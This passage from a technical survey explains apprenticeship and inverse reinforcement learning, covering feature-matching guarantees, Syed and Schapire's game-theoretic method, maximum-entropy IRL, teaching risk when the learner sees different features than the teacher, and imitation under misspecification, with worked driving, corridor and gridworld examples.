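| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0, 0.0 | 20.3, 22.9 | 59.8, 60.4 | 6.6, 7.6 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7, 13.3 | 46.7, 32.0 | 47.0, 57.6 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.0 | 70.6, 74.5 | 29.1, 25.5 |
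| Off-road right, returning to hit cars | 6.0, 5.7 | 0.3, 0.0 | 29.1, 26.7 | 70.6, 73.3 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0, 5.4 | 100.0, 100.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The match is close except for the nasty driver, whose imitator spent 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane and hit slightly more cars. Nobody specified a true reward for these styles, so the experiment can't measure how much reward the learner lost. The recovered weights mostly made sense. For the nice style, they penalised collisions and favoured the right lane, but they gave the left and middle lanes almost equal weight, although the teacher preferred the middle one.

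### Playing against the worst reward

The learner copied the nasty driver's collisions as faithfully as the nice driver's caution. In 2007 Syed and Schapire pointed out, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, that matching the teacher's features guarantees performance close to the teacher's, whether the teacher is good or bad.

They proposed a game in which the learner chooses a policy, or a mixture of policies, and an adversary chooses the weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The learner wants to beat the teacher by as much as possible and the adversary wants to prevent it, so the value of the game is

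v* = max over π of min over w of ⟨w, μ(π) − μ_E⟩.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary chooses the weights first. The learner can then play the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the teacher's.

The ban on negative weights lets the learner do better than the teacher. It means a person has specified the sign of every feature's weight, so more of any feature is never worse, other things being equal. If the learner can increase every feature at once, it beats the teacher whatever the weights are.

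Suppose the teacher immediately parks on the hard shoulder, with μ_E = (1, 0), and the learner is told only that time in either lane is good. A learner that matched the teacher's features would also park. In the game, the learner's best choice is an even mixture of the two lanes, with feature expectations (5.5, 4.5). This exceeds the teacher's by 4.5 on each feature, so v* = 4.5. Under the true weights (0.6, 0.8), the mixture earns 6.9 and the teacher earns 0.6.

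Now suppose the teacher stays in the right lane, with μ_E = (10, 0). No policy can spend more time there, and the adversary can put all the weight on the right lane, so v* = 0. The teacher is still 1.8 short of the optimum, but the learner would have to know how much middle-lane time is worth compared with right-lane time to close that gap. Knowing the signs of the weights guarantees an improvement only on behaviour that is wasteful under every allowed set of weights.

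The game has one column for each deterministic policy, far too many to solve directly. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which adjusts the adversary's weights over T rounds. It starts with a weight W(i) = 1 on each feature i. In each round, the learner rescales the weights to add up to 1, finds the best policy for them, computes its feature expectations μ, and updates

W(i) ← W(i) · β^G(i), where G(i) = [(1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2] / 4.

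When features lie between −1 and 1, G(i) lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the learner is further ahead of the teacher on feature i. The constant β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) is less than 1, so features on which the learner is ahead lose weight relative to features on which it is behind. The next policy therefore concentrates on the features on which the learner is behind. At the end, the learner mixes all T policies in equal proportions.

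With probability at least 1 − δ, this mixture satisfies

R(π) ≥ R(π_E) + v* − ε,

provided that

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Here ε′ is ε/3 if the learner plans exactly, sees long enough trajectories and has features that express the reward exactly. Any error in these reduces ε′, which raises the number of rounds and demonstrations. The bound limits how much worse than the teacher the learner can be, but not how much better.

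The sample bound no longer has a factor of k in front. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 as before, this makes little difference at k = 10, where the bound falls from about 12,000 trajectories to about 11,000. At k = 1,000, it falls from about 2.1 million to about 19,000. The number of rounds also grows more slowly, in proportion to ln k instead of k ln k.

The newer bound requires fewer demonstrations mostly because it measures error in a better way. When the weights add up to 1, an error in the feature expectations can change the reward by no more than the largest error in any one feature. The length of the whole error vector can be √k times as large, and the older bound required more demonstrations because it controlled that length. Abbeel and Ng had also limited the sum of the absolute weights to 1, so the same reasoning should reduce the number of demonstrations their algorithm needs.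 Syed and Schapire believe, after corresponding with Abbeel, that their sample analysis also covers the projection algorithm, and they don't claim that their own algorithm needs fewer demonstrations.

If someone isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v* = 0 and the learner goes back to imitating the teacher. This has little downside, because doubling k barely changes its logarithm.

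A driving simulation by Syed and Schapire showed that knowing the signs of the feature weights can help. Its three features rewarded speed, avoiding contact with other cars, and staying on the road.

| Teacher | Result | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Teacher | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection algorithm | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
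| | Multiplicative weights | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Teacher | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection algorithm | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | medium | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can drive faster than the fast teacher, so v* is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the teacher. Halving the collisions goes beyond that guarantee. In the last row the learner had no demonstrations, so it set μ_E to zero and looked for the policy with the best worst-case reward, which was to drive as fast as possible without risking a crash. It learned the same policy from the terrible driver, so that driver's demonstrations added nothing visible to what the features already contained.

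### The units matter

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, object that the feature-matching guarantee quietly assumes that the learner knows the right scale for each feature. Suppose two features matter equally, with weights of √2/2 each. The teacher's feature expectations are (0, b), with b positive, and the learner's are (−ε, b), so the two are only ε apart. Now multiply the first feature by λ₁ and the second by λ₂ to put them in the units in which the teacher really weighs them equally. The ratio of the learner's reward to the teacher's is

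1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · (ε/b).

This falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows. With ε = 0.1 and b = 1, the learner earns 90 per cent of the teacher's reward if the two scales are equal. If the first feature should have been 100 times larger, the teacher still earns 0.71 but the learner earns −6.4.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. In the learner's original units, the true weights are now (70.7, 0.71), which violates the premise that w* has length at most 1. Multiplying ε by their actual length gives a bound of 7.07, which equals the gap. Dividing the whole reward by 70.7 restores the premise and shrinks the gap to 0.1, but it also reduces the teacher's own total to 0.01. With either scaling, an error that is small in the learner's units can cause a loss far larger than the teacher's total reward. Someone has to choose units in which equal errors matter about equally, and that requires some knowledge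 of the weights, which the method was supposed not to need.

Neu and Szepesvári compared the margin algorithm with their own, which adjusts the weights until the resulting policy agrees as closely as possible with the teacher's actions. It uses natural gradients, which measure each adjustment by how much it changes the policy, so the scale of the features has little effect. On 10 × 10 grids with five features, they mixed the features with a random matrix, which left the true reward expressible in the new features. The margin algorithm's average error rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while theirs stayed at 0.005 or below. When they added noise to the features, the error was 0.247 for the margin algorithm and 0.016 for theirs. They measured error by disagreement with the teacher's actions, which their algorithm minimises and the margin algorithm doesn't. The comparison is therefore better evidence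 that the margin algorithm is sensitive to its features than that it earns less reward.

### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can share the same feature expectations, and the guarantee treats them all alike. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the most random of them, on the principle that a learner shouldn't assume any regularity that the data don't require. In the version that Gleave and Toyer set out, the learner maximises the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s), called the causal entropy, among all policies with μ(π) = μ_E. The solution has reward weights θ, which act as prices on each feature, and chooses actions by

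π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the weighted sum of features for taking action a in state s, plus γ times the expected V of the next state. If one action's Q is higher than another's by 1, the learner takes it about 2.7 times as often. To find the weights θ, the learner repeatedly computes this policy, then raises the weight of any feature it has too little of compared with the teacher and lowers the weight of any it has too much of. The resulting weights also make the demonstrations most likely if the teacher chooses actions by this formula. The single policy that results has the same guarantee as any other that matches the teacher's feature expectations, but the entropy principle adds no evidence about what the teacher wants.

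The word "causal" matters when the environment is random. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the original method chose the most random distribution over whole trajectories that matched the teacher's features. Gleave and Toyer show that applying its formula to random environments makes the learner seek risk. The formula can give a high probability to any trajectory with a high enough reward, including one that depends on luck the agent can't control. An agent choosing between a long safe path and a risky shortcut may then take the shortcut because a successful shortcut has a high reward. Causal entropy removes this problem by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

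### Learning when the environment is unknown

The algorithms so far require the transition probabilities, both to plan and to compute μ(π). In 2007, Syed and Schapire sketched a way to avoid this by estimating the transitions from the teacher's trajectories and treating any action the teacher rarely took as leading to a dead end. But the number of trajectories needed grows with the cube of the number of states, which loses the main advantage of using features.

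Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, remove the dependence on the number of states for linear Markov decision processes, where both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In their setting, the learner sees the feature values of states the teacher visited but not the teacher's actions. It isn't told how the environment works, but it can practise in it.

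Their algorithm has the same structure as the game. One part raises the weights on features where the teacher is ahead, and the other improves the policy for the current weights, with a bonus for trying actions whose effects are uncertain. Write H for 1/(1 − γ), d for the total number of features, W for the largest possible length of the reward weights and |A| for the number of actions. Leaving out constants and most logarithms, the learner gets within ε of the teacher using

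- W²H²/ε² observations of the teacher's features, and
- d³H^4.5 log|A| / ε² practice episodes.

Moulin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can use fewer teacher observations than this, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound depends on ε and γ in the same way as Syed and Schapire's 2007 bound, so that dependence can hardly be improved when actions are hidden. The learner needs more practice episodes than teacher observations. Doubling H multiplies the number of episodes by about 23, but the best known lower bound is dH²/ε², so fewer episodes may be enough.

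A learner that sees only the teacher's states, not the actions, can't avoid some practice. For example, an environment might have a good state and a bad one, with a teacher who spends slightly more time in the good one. With unlimited data, the learner knows exactly how often the teacher was in each state, but not which action leads to the good state. If the data include the teacher's actions, a learner can copy them without practising. It then needs only on the order of 1/ε observations if the teacher always takes the same action in the same state.

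### Learning from correct answers

The same game applies to training language models. In supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning, developers take questions paired with good answers and adjust a model to make those answers as likely as possible. But a mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and a user needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines whether a model can learn to answer correctly without learning which correct answer the teacher would give.

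They treat each question as a one-step decision. The learner has a finite set 𝓡 of candidate rules for which answers are correct. One of these rules is true, and the learner assumes nothing about how the teacher chooses among correct answers. The reward is linear if every candidate rule has its own feature, equal to 1 if the rule accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The true weight vector then has a 1 for the true rule and 0 everywhere else. The number of features is |𝓡|, which may be very large, but Syed and Schapire's bound depends only on its logarithm. If a neural network with N 32-bit parameters represents the rule, the base-2 logarithm of |𝓡| is at most 32N.

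Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, which makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail in this setting even with a perfect teacher and unlimited data. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers to a question, a false rule accepts 100, and the only answer they share is the one the teacher always gives. A model that chooses evenly among the answers the false rule accepts gives the teacher's answer a probability of 1/100, while a model that does the same with the true rule gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the model based on the false rule, which is right 1 per cent of the time. A model that could put all its probability on the demonstrated answer would avoid this problem, but Joshi and colleagues give another example in which such models can fail on questions that weren't in the training data.

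Their own learner starts each rule with a weight of 1 and answers each question with the answer that has the most total weight from the rules that accept it. After seeing the teacher's answer, it deletes every rule that rejects that answer. It then doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer. It gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right.

This learner makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes, so at most 19 with a million rules. When it makes a mistake, its answer has at least as much weight behind it as the teacher's, so doubling adds no more weight than deleting removes. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value of |𝓡|. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which the learner never deletes. After M mistakes that weight is 2^M, so 2^M ≤ |𝓡|. In the example with 101 and 100 answers, both rules support the shared answer, so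 the learner gives it every time and never makes a mistake.

If the teacher is always right, the number of demonstrations needed grows as log|𝓡|/ε, compared with log|𝓡|/ε² when Syed and Schapire's result is adapted. Ignoring constants, this is 100 times fewer demonstrations at an error rate of 1 per cent. With imperfect teachers, the number needed rises gradually towards the log|𝓡|/ε² rate. The learner also needs only one pass through the demonstrations.

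Joshi and colleagues distinguish this approach from both cloning and inferring the teacher's reward. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, a learner scores perfectly without any data, but it still couldn't reproduce the teacher's habits on unseen questions, however much data it had. The weights on the rules only show where the learner might be doing worse than the teacher; they don't explain the teacher's behaviour. A practical version for language models is still an open problem. Applied directly, the method stores a separate weight for every rule, so its memory and running time grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

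## Teaching risk when the learner lacks some of the teacher's features

The feature-matching guarantee assumes that the learner observes the features the teacher cares about. Haug and colleagues worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the learner observes different features.

They assume that in each state the learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is an ℓ × k matrix they call the learner's worldview. A can delete, combine or rescale features. In the running example, the driver's two features are being in the right lane and being in the middle lane, with weights w* = (0.6, 0.8). A car that detects only the right lane has A = (1 0). A car that can tell it is in one of these lanes, but not which one, has A = (1 1), because its single reading is the sum of the two features.

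Since A is linear, a policy with feature expectations μ(π) has feature expectations Aμ(π) in the learner's worldview. In the car example with A = (1 1), staying in the right lane has feature expectations (10, 0) and moving to the middle lane at once has (1, 9), so both give the learner a total of 10. The learner can therefore stay in the right lane and still perfectly match, in its worldview, a teacher who moves to the middle lane. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because they would give the same total.

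### Three ways to define the risk

The kernel of A, written ker A, contains every vector v with Av = 0. These are the changes in features that the learner can't detect, so two policies look the same to it exactly when the difference between their feature expectations lies in the kernel. How much this matters depends on how much the teacher cares about those changes. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

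ρ(A; w*) = max { ⟨w*, v⟩ : v in ker A, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 },

which is the most that an undetectable change of length 1 can add to the true reward.

The risk ρ is also the length of pr(w*), the projection of w* onto the kernel. This projection is the part of w* hidden from the learner. The visible part is orthogonal to the kernel, so ⟨w*, v⟩ = ⟨pr(w*), v⟩ for any v in the kernel. This inner product is largest when v points along pr(w*), which gives ρ = ‖pr(w*)‖. Because w* has length 1, ρ is the cosine of the angle between w* and the kernel. It ranges from 0, when the learner can see everything that matters, to 1, when it can see none of it.

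The car that sees only the right lane can't detect changes in the direction (0, 1), so its risk is 0.8. The car that sees only the middle lane has a risk of 0.6. For the car that can't tell the lanes apart, the undetectable direction is (0.71, −0.71), and the risk is only 0.14 because this driver values the two lanes almost equally. All three cars have one sensor reading for two features, so the number of missing dimensions is a poor guide to the risk.

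"Teaching risk" has a different meaning in machine teaching, the study of how a teacher should choose training data for a learner. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use it for any measure of how dissatisfied the teacher is with what the learner learns. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply that meaning to a learner who shares the teacher's features, and measure the risk by the true reward the learner loses. Haug and colleagues' teaching risk doesn't depend on what the learner has learned, so anyone who knows A and w* can calculate it before the first demonstration.

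### A corridor with one visible cell

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell has its own feature. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. Under the best policy, the agent walks to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells.

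The learner sees only the feature for the middle cell. Since that cell has a reward of 0, w* lies entirely in the kernel and ρ = 1. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy, the learner observes only how often the teacher passes through the middle cell. The mirror-image policy, which walks to the left end, passes through the middle cell equally often but is the worst policy in the corridor.

The teacher could instead demonstrate a mediocre policy that walks to the middle and then alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. The mirror image of this policy alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is also bad, but much less so. The table gives the expected rewards at γ = 0.9, with w* scaled to length 1.

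| Demonstration | Teacher's reward | Worst reward for a learner that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy: go to the right-hand end | 3.9 | −3.9 |
| Mediocre policy: stay around the middle | 1.3 | −1.3 |

The mediocre demonstration is therefore better only in the worst case. A learner that chose between the teacher's policy and its mirror image with equal probability would average zero after either demonstration. A maximum-entropy learner would also average zero, because the most random policy that fits the data treats left and right alike. A lucky learner would earn 3.9 after the best demonstration but only 1.3 after the mediocre one.

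The example also depends on the learner using only feature totals. If the learner could tell the five cells apart and had a record of the teacher's moves, it could copy the steps to the right without inferring why they were good. Teaching risk applies to learners that evaluate policies by their features, as the algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and their successors do.

An optimal demonstration can also mislead a learner that sees every relevant feature but has constraints of its own. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid where collecting a star earns 1.0 and collecting a plus earns 0.9. The best policy stays at the nearest star, which the learner can't reach because it avoids certain cells. The learner adopts the permitted policy whose feature expectations are closest to the demonstration's, and earns less than if it had copied a teacher who took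 the constraint into account.

### The performance bound

Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the loss when the learner matches the teacher approximately in its own worldview. If ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε, where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_L the learner's, then

|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

σ(A) measures the strength of the learner's weakest sensor reading. It is the smallest value of ‖Av‖ among unit vectors v orthogonal to the kernel. To prove the theorem, let d = μ(π_T) − μ(π_L), and write d = h + u, where the hidden part h is in the kernel and the visible part u is orthogonal to it.

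1. The reward is linear in the teacher's features, so R(π_T) − R(π_L) = ⟨w*, d⟩ = ⟨w*, h⟩ + ⟨w*, u⟩.
2. By the definition of teaching risk, |⟨w*, h⟩| ≤ ρ‖h‖.
3. A part of d at right angles to the rest can't be longer than d, and d can't be longer than the diameter. Hence ‖h‖ ≤ ‖d‖ ≤ diam μ(Π), and the hidden part costs at most ρ · diam μ(Π).
4. Since Ah = 0, Au = Ad, and so ‖Au‖ < ε.
5. By the definition of σ(A), ‖u‖ ≤ ‖Au‖/σ(A) < ε/σ(A).
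6. Since w* has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |⟨w*, u⟩| ≤ ‖u‖ < ε/σ(A).

Adding the limits on the hidden and visible parts gives the theorem.

If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own worldview, the bound is ρ · diam μ(Π). No learner can lose more than the diameter, so ρ is the fraction of this trivial bound that remains. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond the trivial bound when ρ = 1, and it reduces to the original feature-matching guarantee, with ε divided by σ(A), when ρ = 0. If the teacher is optimal and both terms of the bound are small, the learner is near-optimal.

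Suppose the driver moves to the middle lane immediately. The diameter in that example is 12.7. The table compares the theorem's bound with the most a learner can lose while matching the driver perfectly.

| What the car detects | ρ | Bound | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a lane, but not which one | 0.14 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Middle lane only | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Right lane only | 0.8 | 10.2 | 7.2 |

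The bound is exact for the car that can't distinguish the lanes. The car that detects only the middle lane loses no performance, despite its high risk, because no other policy spends as much time in that lane. The car that detects only the right lane can match the driver's time in that lane by pulling on to the hard shoulder.

A one-step decision shows one source of slack in the theorem's bound. Suppose the options have features (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the teacher weights both features equally at 0.707, and the learner sees only the first, so ρ = 0.707. The teacher chooses (1, 1). A learner that matches the first feature may choose (1, 0) and lose 0.707. The diameter is the diagonal of the square, 1.414, so the bound is 0.707 × 1.414 = 1. Options that look the same to this learner are at most 1 apart, and using that distance instead of the diameter would lower the bound to 0.707,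 the exact loss in this example.

The term with σ(A) accounts for readings that are faint but not absent. Suppose a car detects both lanes, but its reading for the middle lane is a hundred times too small. Then ρ = 0, but σ(A) = 0.01. If the learner matches the teacher to within ε = 0.05 in its own readings, it can still be wrong by 5 about the middle lane. That would lower the true reward by 4, which is within the bound of 0.05/0.01 = 5. Multiplying every reading by 100 wouldn't help, because it would also multiply ε by 100. Adding a faint sensor can therefore lower the teaching risk but still leave a weak guarantee.

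### Whether the best policy can look best

A learner might hope to notice that a feature is missing because no reward it can express makes the teacher's behaviour optimal. Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 suggests that this is what would happen. If ρ > 0, an optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward of the form ⟨w, Aφ(s)⟩. (The zero reward has to be an exception, since every policy is optimal under it.)

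The proof assumes that μ(Π) is a solid region with a smooth boundary. The optimal policy then lies at a boundary point where the surface is at right angles to w*. If ρ > 0, some direction that the learner can't detect leads from that point into the interior, so the learner can't distinguish the optimal policy from an interior one. From an interior point there is room to move in every direction. Therefore, for any nonzero reward weights on the features the learner can see, some other policy earns more reward under those weights than the optimal policy does.

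For example, suppose μ(Π) is a disc of radius 1 around zero, the two weights are equal, and the learner sees only the first feature. The best point is (0.71, 0.71). The learner sees 0.71 of the first feature, while the point (1, 0) would have given 1. A learner that trusts the teacher can conclude that the teacher cares about something besides the first feature.

Theorem 2 limits how bad the optimal policy can look. It states that for some weight vector w_L of length 1, the optimal policy π* satisfies

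max over μ in μ(Π) of ⟨w_L, Aμ⟩ − ⟨w_L, Aμ(π*)⟩ ≤ diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The main step is short. Under the true reward, no policy beats π*. The hidden part of w* can account for a difference of at most ρ · diam μ(Π) between two policies, so under the visible part alone no policy beats π* by more than that. The learner can express a reward that uses only the visible part. The other factors come from rescaling its weights to length 1 in the learner's own units.

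When ρ is small, the optimal policy is therefore near-optimal under some reward the learner could hold. But the shortfall is at most ‖A‖ · diam μ(Π) for any weight vector of length 1, so Theorem 2 improves on this bound only when ρ/√(1 − ρ²) is less than 1, or ρ is below about 0.71.

The assumption that μ(Π) has a smooth boundary is a bigger problem for Proposition 1. Haug and colleagues call it a technical assumption that only the proofs need. But their setting has finitely many states and actions, so μ(Π) is a polytope by the result of Karwowski and colleagues. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) also describes a polytope for tasks of fixed length. With two or more features, a polytope has corners or is flat, so the assumption fails.

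The conclusion can fail too. In the four-option example, the teacher's choice is (1, 1) and ρ = 0.707, yet a learner that values only the first feature considers (1, 1) optimal, tied with (1, 0). On the disc, the teacher gave up some of the first feature to get more of the second, which was evidence that a feature was missing. Replacing the disc with a square removes this evidence, because the teacher can have the maximum of both features at the corner.

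In general, the teacher's policy looks optimal to the learner if the learner can express a non-zero reward that favours that policy's corner of the polytope. For example, a driver who immediately moves to the middle lane looks optimal to a car that sees only the right lane, because a penalty for the right lane explains the move. That penalty fits every demonstration, but it rates the hard shoulder as highly as the middle lane, and following it can lose 7.2 in reward. A polytope with very many small faces may behave more like the disc, since each corner is then optimal for only a narrow range of weights.

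A learner can estimate how much missing information would matter, even if the data don't reveal what is missing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for records that may omit some of what the demonstrator saw. The method adds one unknown factor to each trajectory to represent all the missing context, without trying to reconstruct the missing observations. If it finds little potential missingness, an analyst can be more confident using the records to evaluate or train other policies.

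### Random worldviews in a gridworld

Haug and colleagues tested how risk relates to performance on a 20 × 20 grid divided into 100 macrocells, each with 2 × 2 cells and its own feature. For each of three discount factors, they drew five random worldview matrices with ℓ rows for every ℓ from 1 to 100, giving 500 learners. In each run, they drew new reward weights at random, and the learner used the projection algorithm to match an optimal teacher as it appeared in the learner's worldview.

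The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Learners with a low risk reliably did well, and many with a high risk did too, though some did badly. Haug and colleagues describe their bound as overly conservative in general. Learners with a high risk also did better when γ was larger. A learner that knows the location of one good macrocell can walk there from any distance if there is little discounting, but heavy discounting means it has to find a reward nearby, so it needs to know where more of them are.

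The bound is so loose because several steps in the proof assume the worst case. The inequality |⟨w*, h⟩| ≤ ρ‖h‖ is exact only if h, the hidden difference between teacher and learner, is parallel to the hidden part of w*. In a 50-dimensional kernel, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to that part, and its typical effect on the reward is only 1/√50, or about a seventh, of the worst case. The proof also assumes that h is as long as the diameter, though teacher and learner may be much closer together.

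The diameter overstates how much true reward a policy can lose on this grid. Suppose γ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, the agent can reach any macrocell at once. The feature expectations of staying forever in two different macrocells are then 14.1 apart, which is the diameter. But if w* has length 1 and a random direction, its 100 weights are typically about 0.1 in size, and the best and worst are around 0.25 and −0.25. The best and worst policies therefore differ by only about 5 in true reward. Under these assumptions, the bound rules out the worst policy only if ρ is below about 0.35.

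Random worldviews seldom have a risk that low. The kernel of a random matrix with ℓ rows is a random subspace with k − ℓ dimensions, and ρ² is the squared length of the projection of w* onto it. Turning the problem round gives the average. Fix the subspace as the last k − ℓ coordinates and let the unit vector w* be random instead. Its k squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/k, so

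average of ρ² = (k − ℓ)/k.

The same result is an exercise in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), and *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains it with Pythagoras' theorem. The table gives the square root of the average for k = 100.

| Dimensions the learner sees | Average ρ² | Typical ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

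A learner that sees 90 of 100 dimensions still has a teaching risk of about a third of the trivial bound. A tail bound in *High-Dimensional Statistics* implies that, with ten dimensions hidden, the chance of a risk below 0.16 is at most about 4 per cent.

Because ρ stays close to √((k − ℓ)/k) for random worldviews, the learners with low risk in the gridworld experiment were nearly always the ones that saw more dimensions. A plot of performance against risk is therefore almost a plot of performance against the number of dimensions. Separating the effects of risk and the number of dimensions would require an experiment that keeps ℓ fixed and varies which features are hidden.

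Random worldviews are also a pessimistic case. If the learner could add w* as a feature, the risk would fall to zero in one step, but that would amount to giving it the reward. Haug and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm for the realistic case where the teacher must choose features from a limited list.

### When the learner can't behave like the teacher

Teaching risk concerns a learner that misjudges which outcomes are good, but a learner may also be unable to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. For example, a self-driving car may fail to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction, and a humanoid robot may lack the strength to jump like the person it is copying. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study this case, where the teacher's policy isn't among those the learner can follow. They call the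 resulting loss misspecification error, and more demonstrations or computation can't remove it.

Behaviour cloning can turn a small mismatch between learner and teacher into a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories that two policies produce. It gives examples in which some policy available to the learner is within ε² of the teacher's, but cloning selects one at a distance of order ε²H, where H is the number of steps. If ε² is 0.001 and the task lasts 1,000 steps, the cloned policy may have little in common with the teacher's.

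The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an impractical estimator keeps the distance within a constant factor of the best possible, however long the task is. But for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, as cloning does, the factor grows in proportion to H. For policies that choose actions using a weighted sum of known features, they show that no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow much more slowly than a power of H, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When there are only two actions, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to H divided by any chosen constant.

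A learner with a memory can sometimes infer what it can't see. For example, a car that can't detect a traffic light may still infer that it's red because the cars ahead have stopped. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a bound for a learner whose policy depends on the history so far. If the history predicts the teacher's private information to within δ at each step, the prediction error adds at most 2δT² to the loss over T steps. Because this term grows with the square of T, keeping it below 1 in a 100-step task requires δ below 0.00005.

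A learner that can't copy the teacher everywhere has to make some mistakes, but practising in the environment can reduce the damage by showing it which ones do the most harm. In principle, a learner that already knows how the environment works can calculate this without practising. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that compares every pair of available policies with the demonstrations. With unlimited data, its loss is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest distance between the teacher's state-action frequencies and those of any available policy. At γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.02, that is 0.6 out of a possible 10. But there are far too many pairs of neural networks to compare. Without assumptions about the environment or the available policies, the number of queries an algorithm needs can also grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the teacher answers questions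 about the value of any action.

Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy, as in Syed and Schapire's game. To avoid exploring the whole environment, it starts the learner's practice from chosen states, such as those in the demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations, its loss is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(ln|𝓡| / n),

where ε_opt is the error in each policy improvement, 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More practice reduces the last two terms. The misspecification error is H·ε_Π. Here ε_Π compares the improvement available from choosing the best action in every state the teacher visits with the improvement available from the learner's own policies, in the worst case over current policies and candidate rewards.

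The first term grows in proportion to H, whereas Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that the errors of every purely offline method compound. The guarantee is still useful only when ε_Π is small. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no policy can lose more than H, and the bound rules nothing out once ε_Π reaches 1. In a 100-step task with ε_Π = 0.05, a learner would lose at most 5 to misspecification.

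The choice of starting states also matters, because practising from the teacher's states is wasted effort if the learner can never reach them by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a barrier blocked the teacher's route. With GUITAR, the learner started practising from states along a route it could follow, and this was the only interactive method that solved the maze. GUITAR also learned faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when the learner's limbs and joints differed from the teacher's. In both tests, the starting states came from the best policy the learner could follow, which a real learner wouldn't have in advance.

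However, practice doesn't reduce the teaching risk. GUITAR's guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, so the learner must be able to evaluate everything the teacher cares about. In the corridor, a learner that sees only the middle cell could walk up and down indefinitely without discovering that the right-hand end is better.

Asking the teacher what to do can provide information that practice can't. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that visits states by following its own policy and asks the teacher for the right action there. The paper's algorithm, OVI, needs only a set of candidate value functions that includes the teacher's, which gives the expected total reward after each action. It doesn't need to represent the teacher's policy, and the value function can be much simpler than the policy. For instance,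 a driver may choose between two equally good petrol stations by the colour of their signs. The driver's policy then depends on the colour, but the value function can ignore it.

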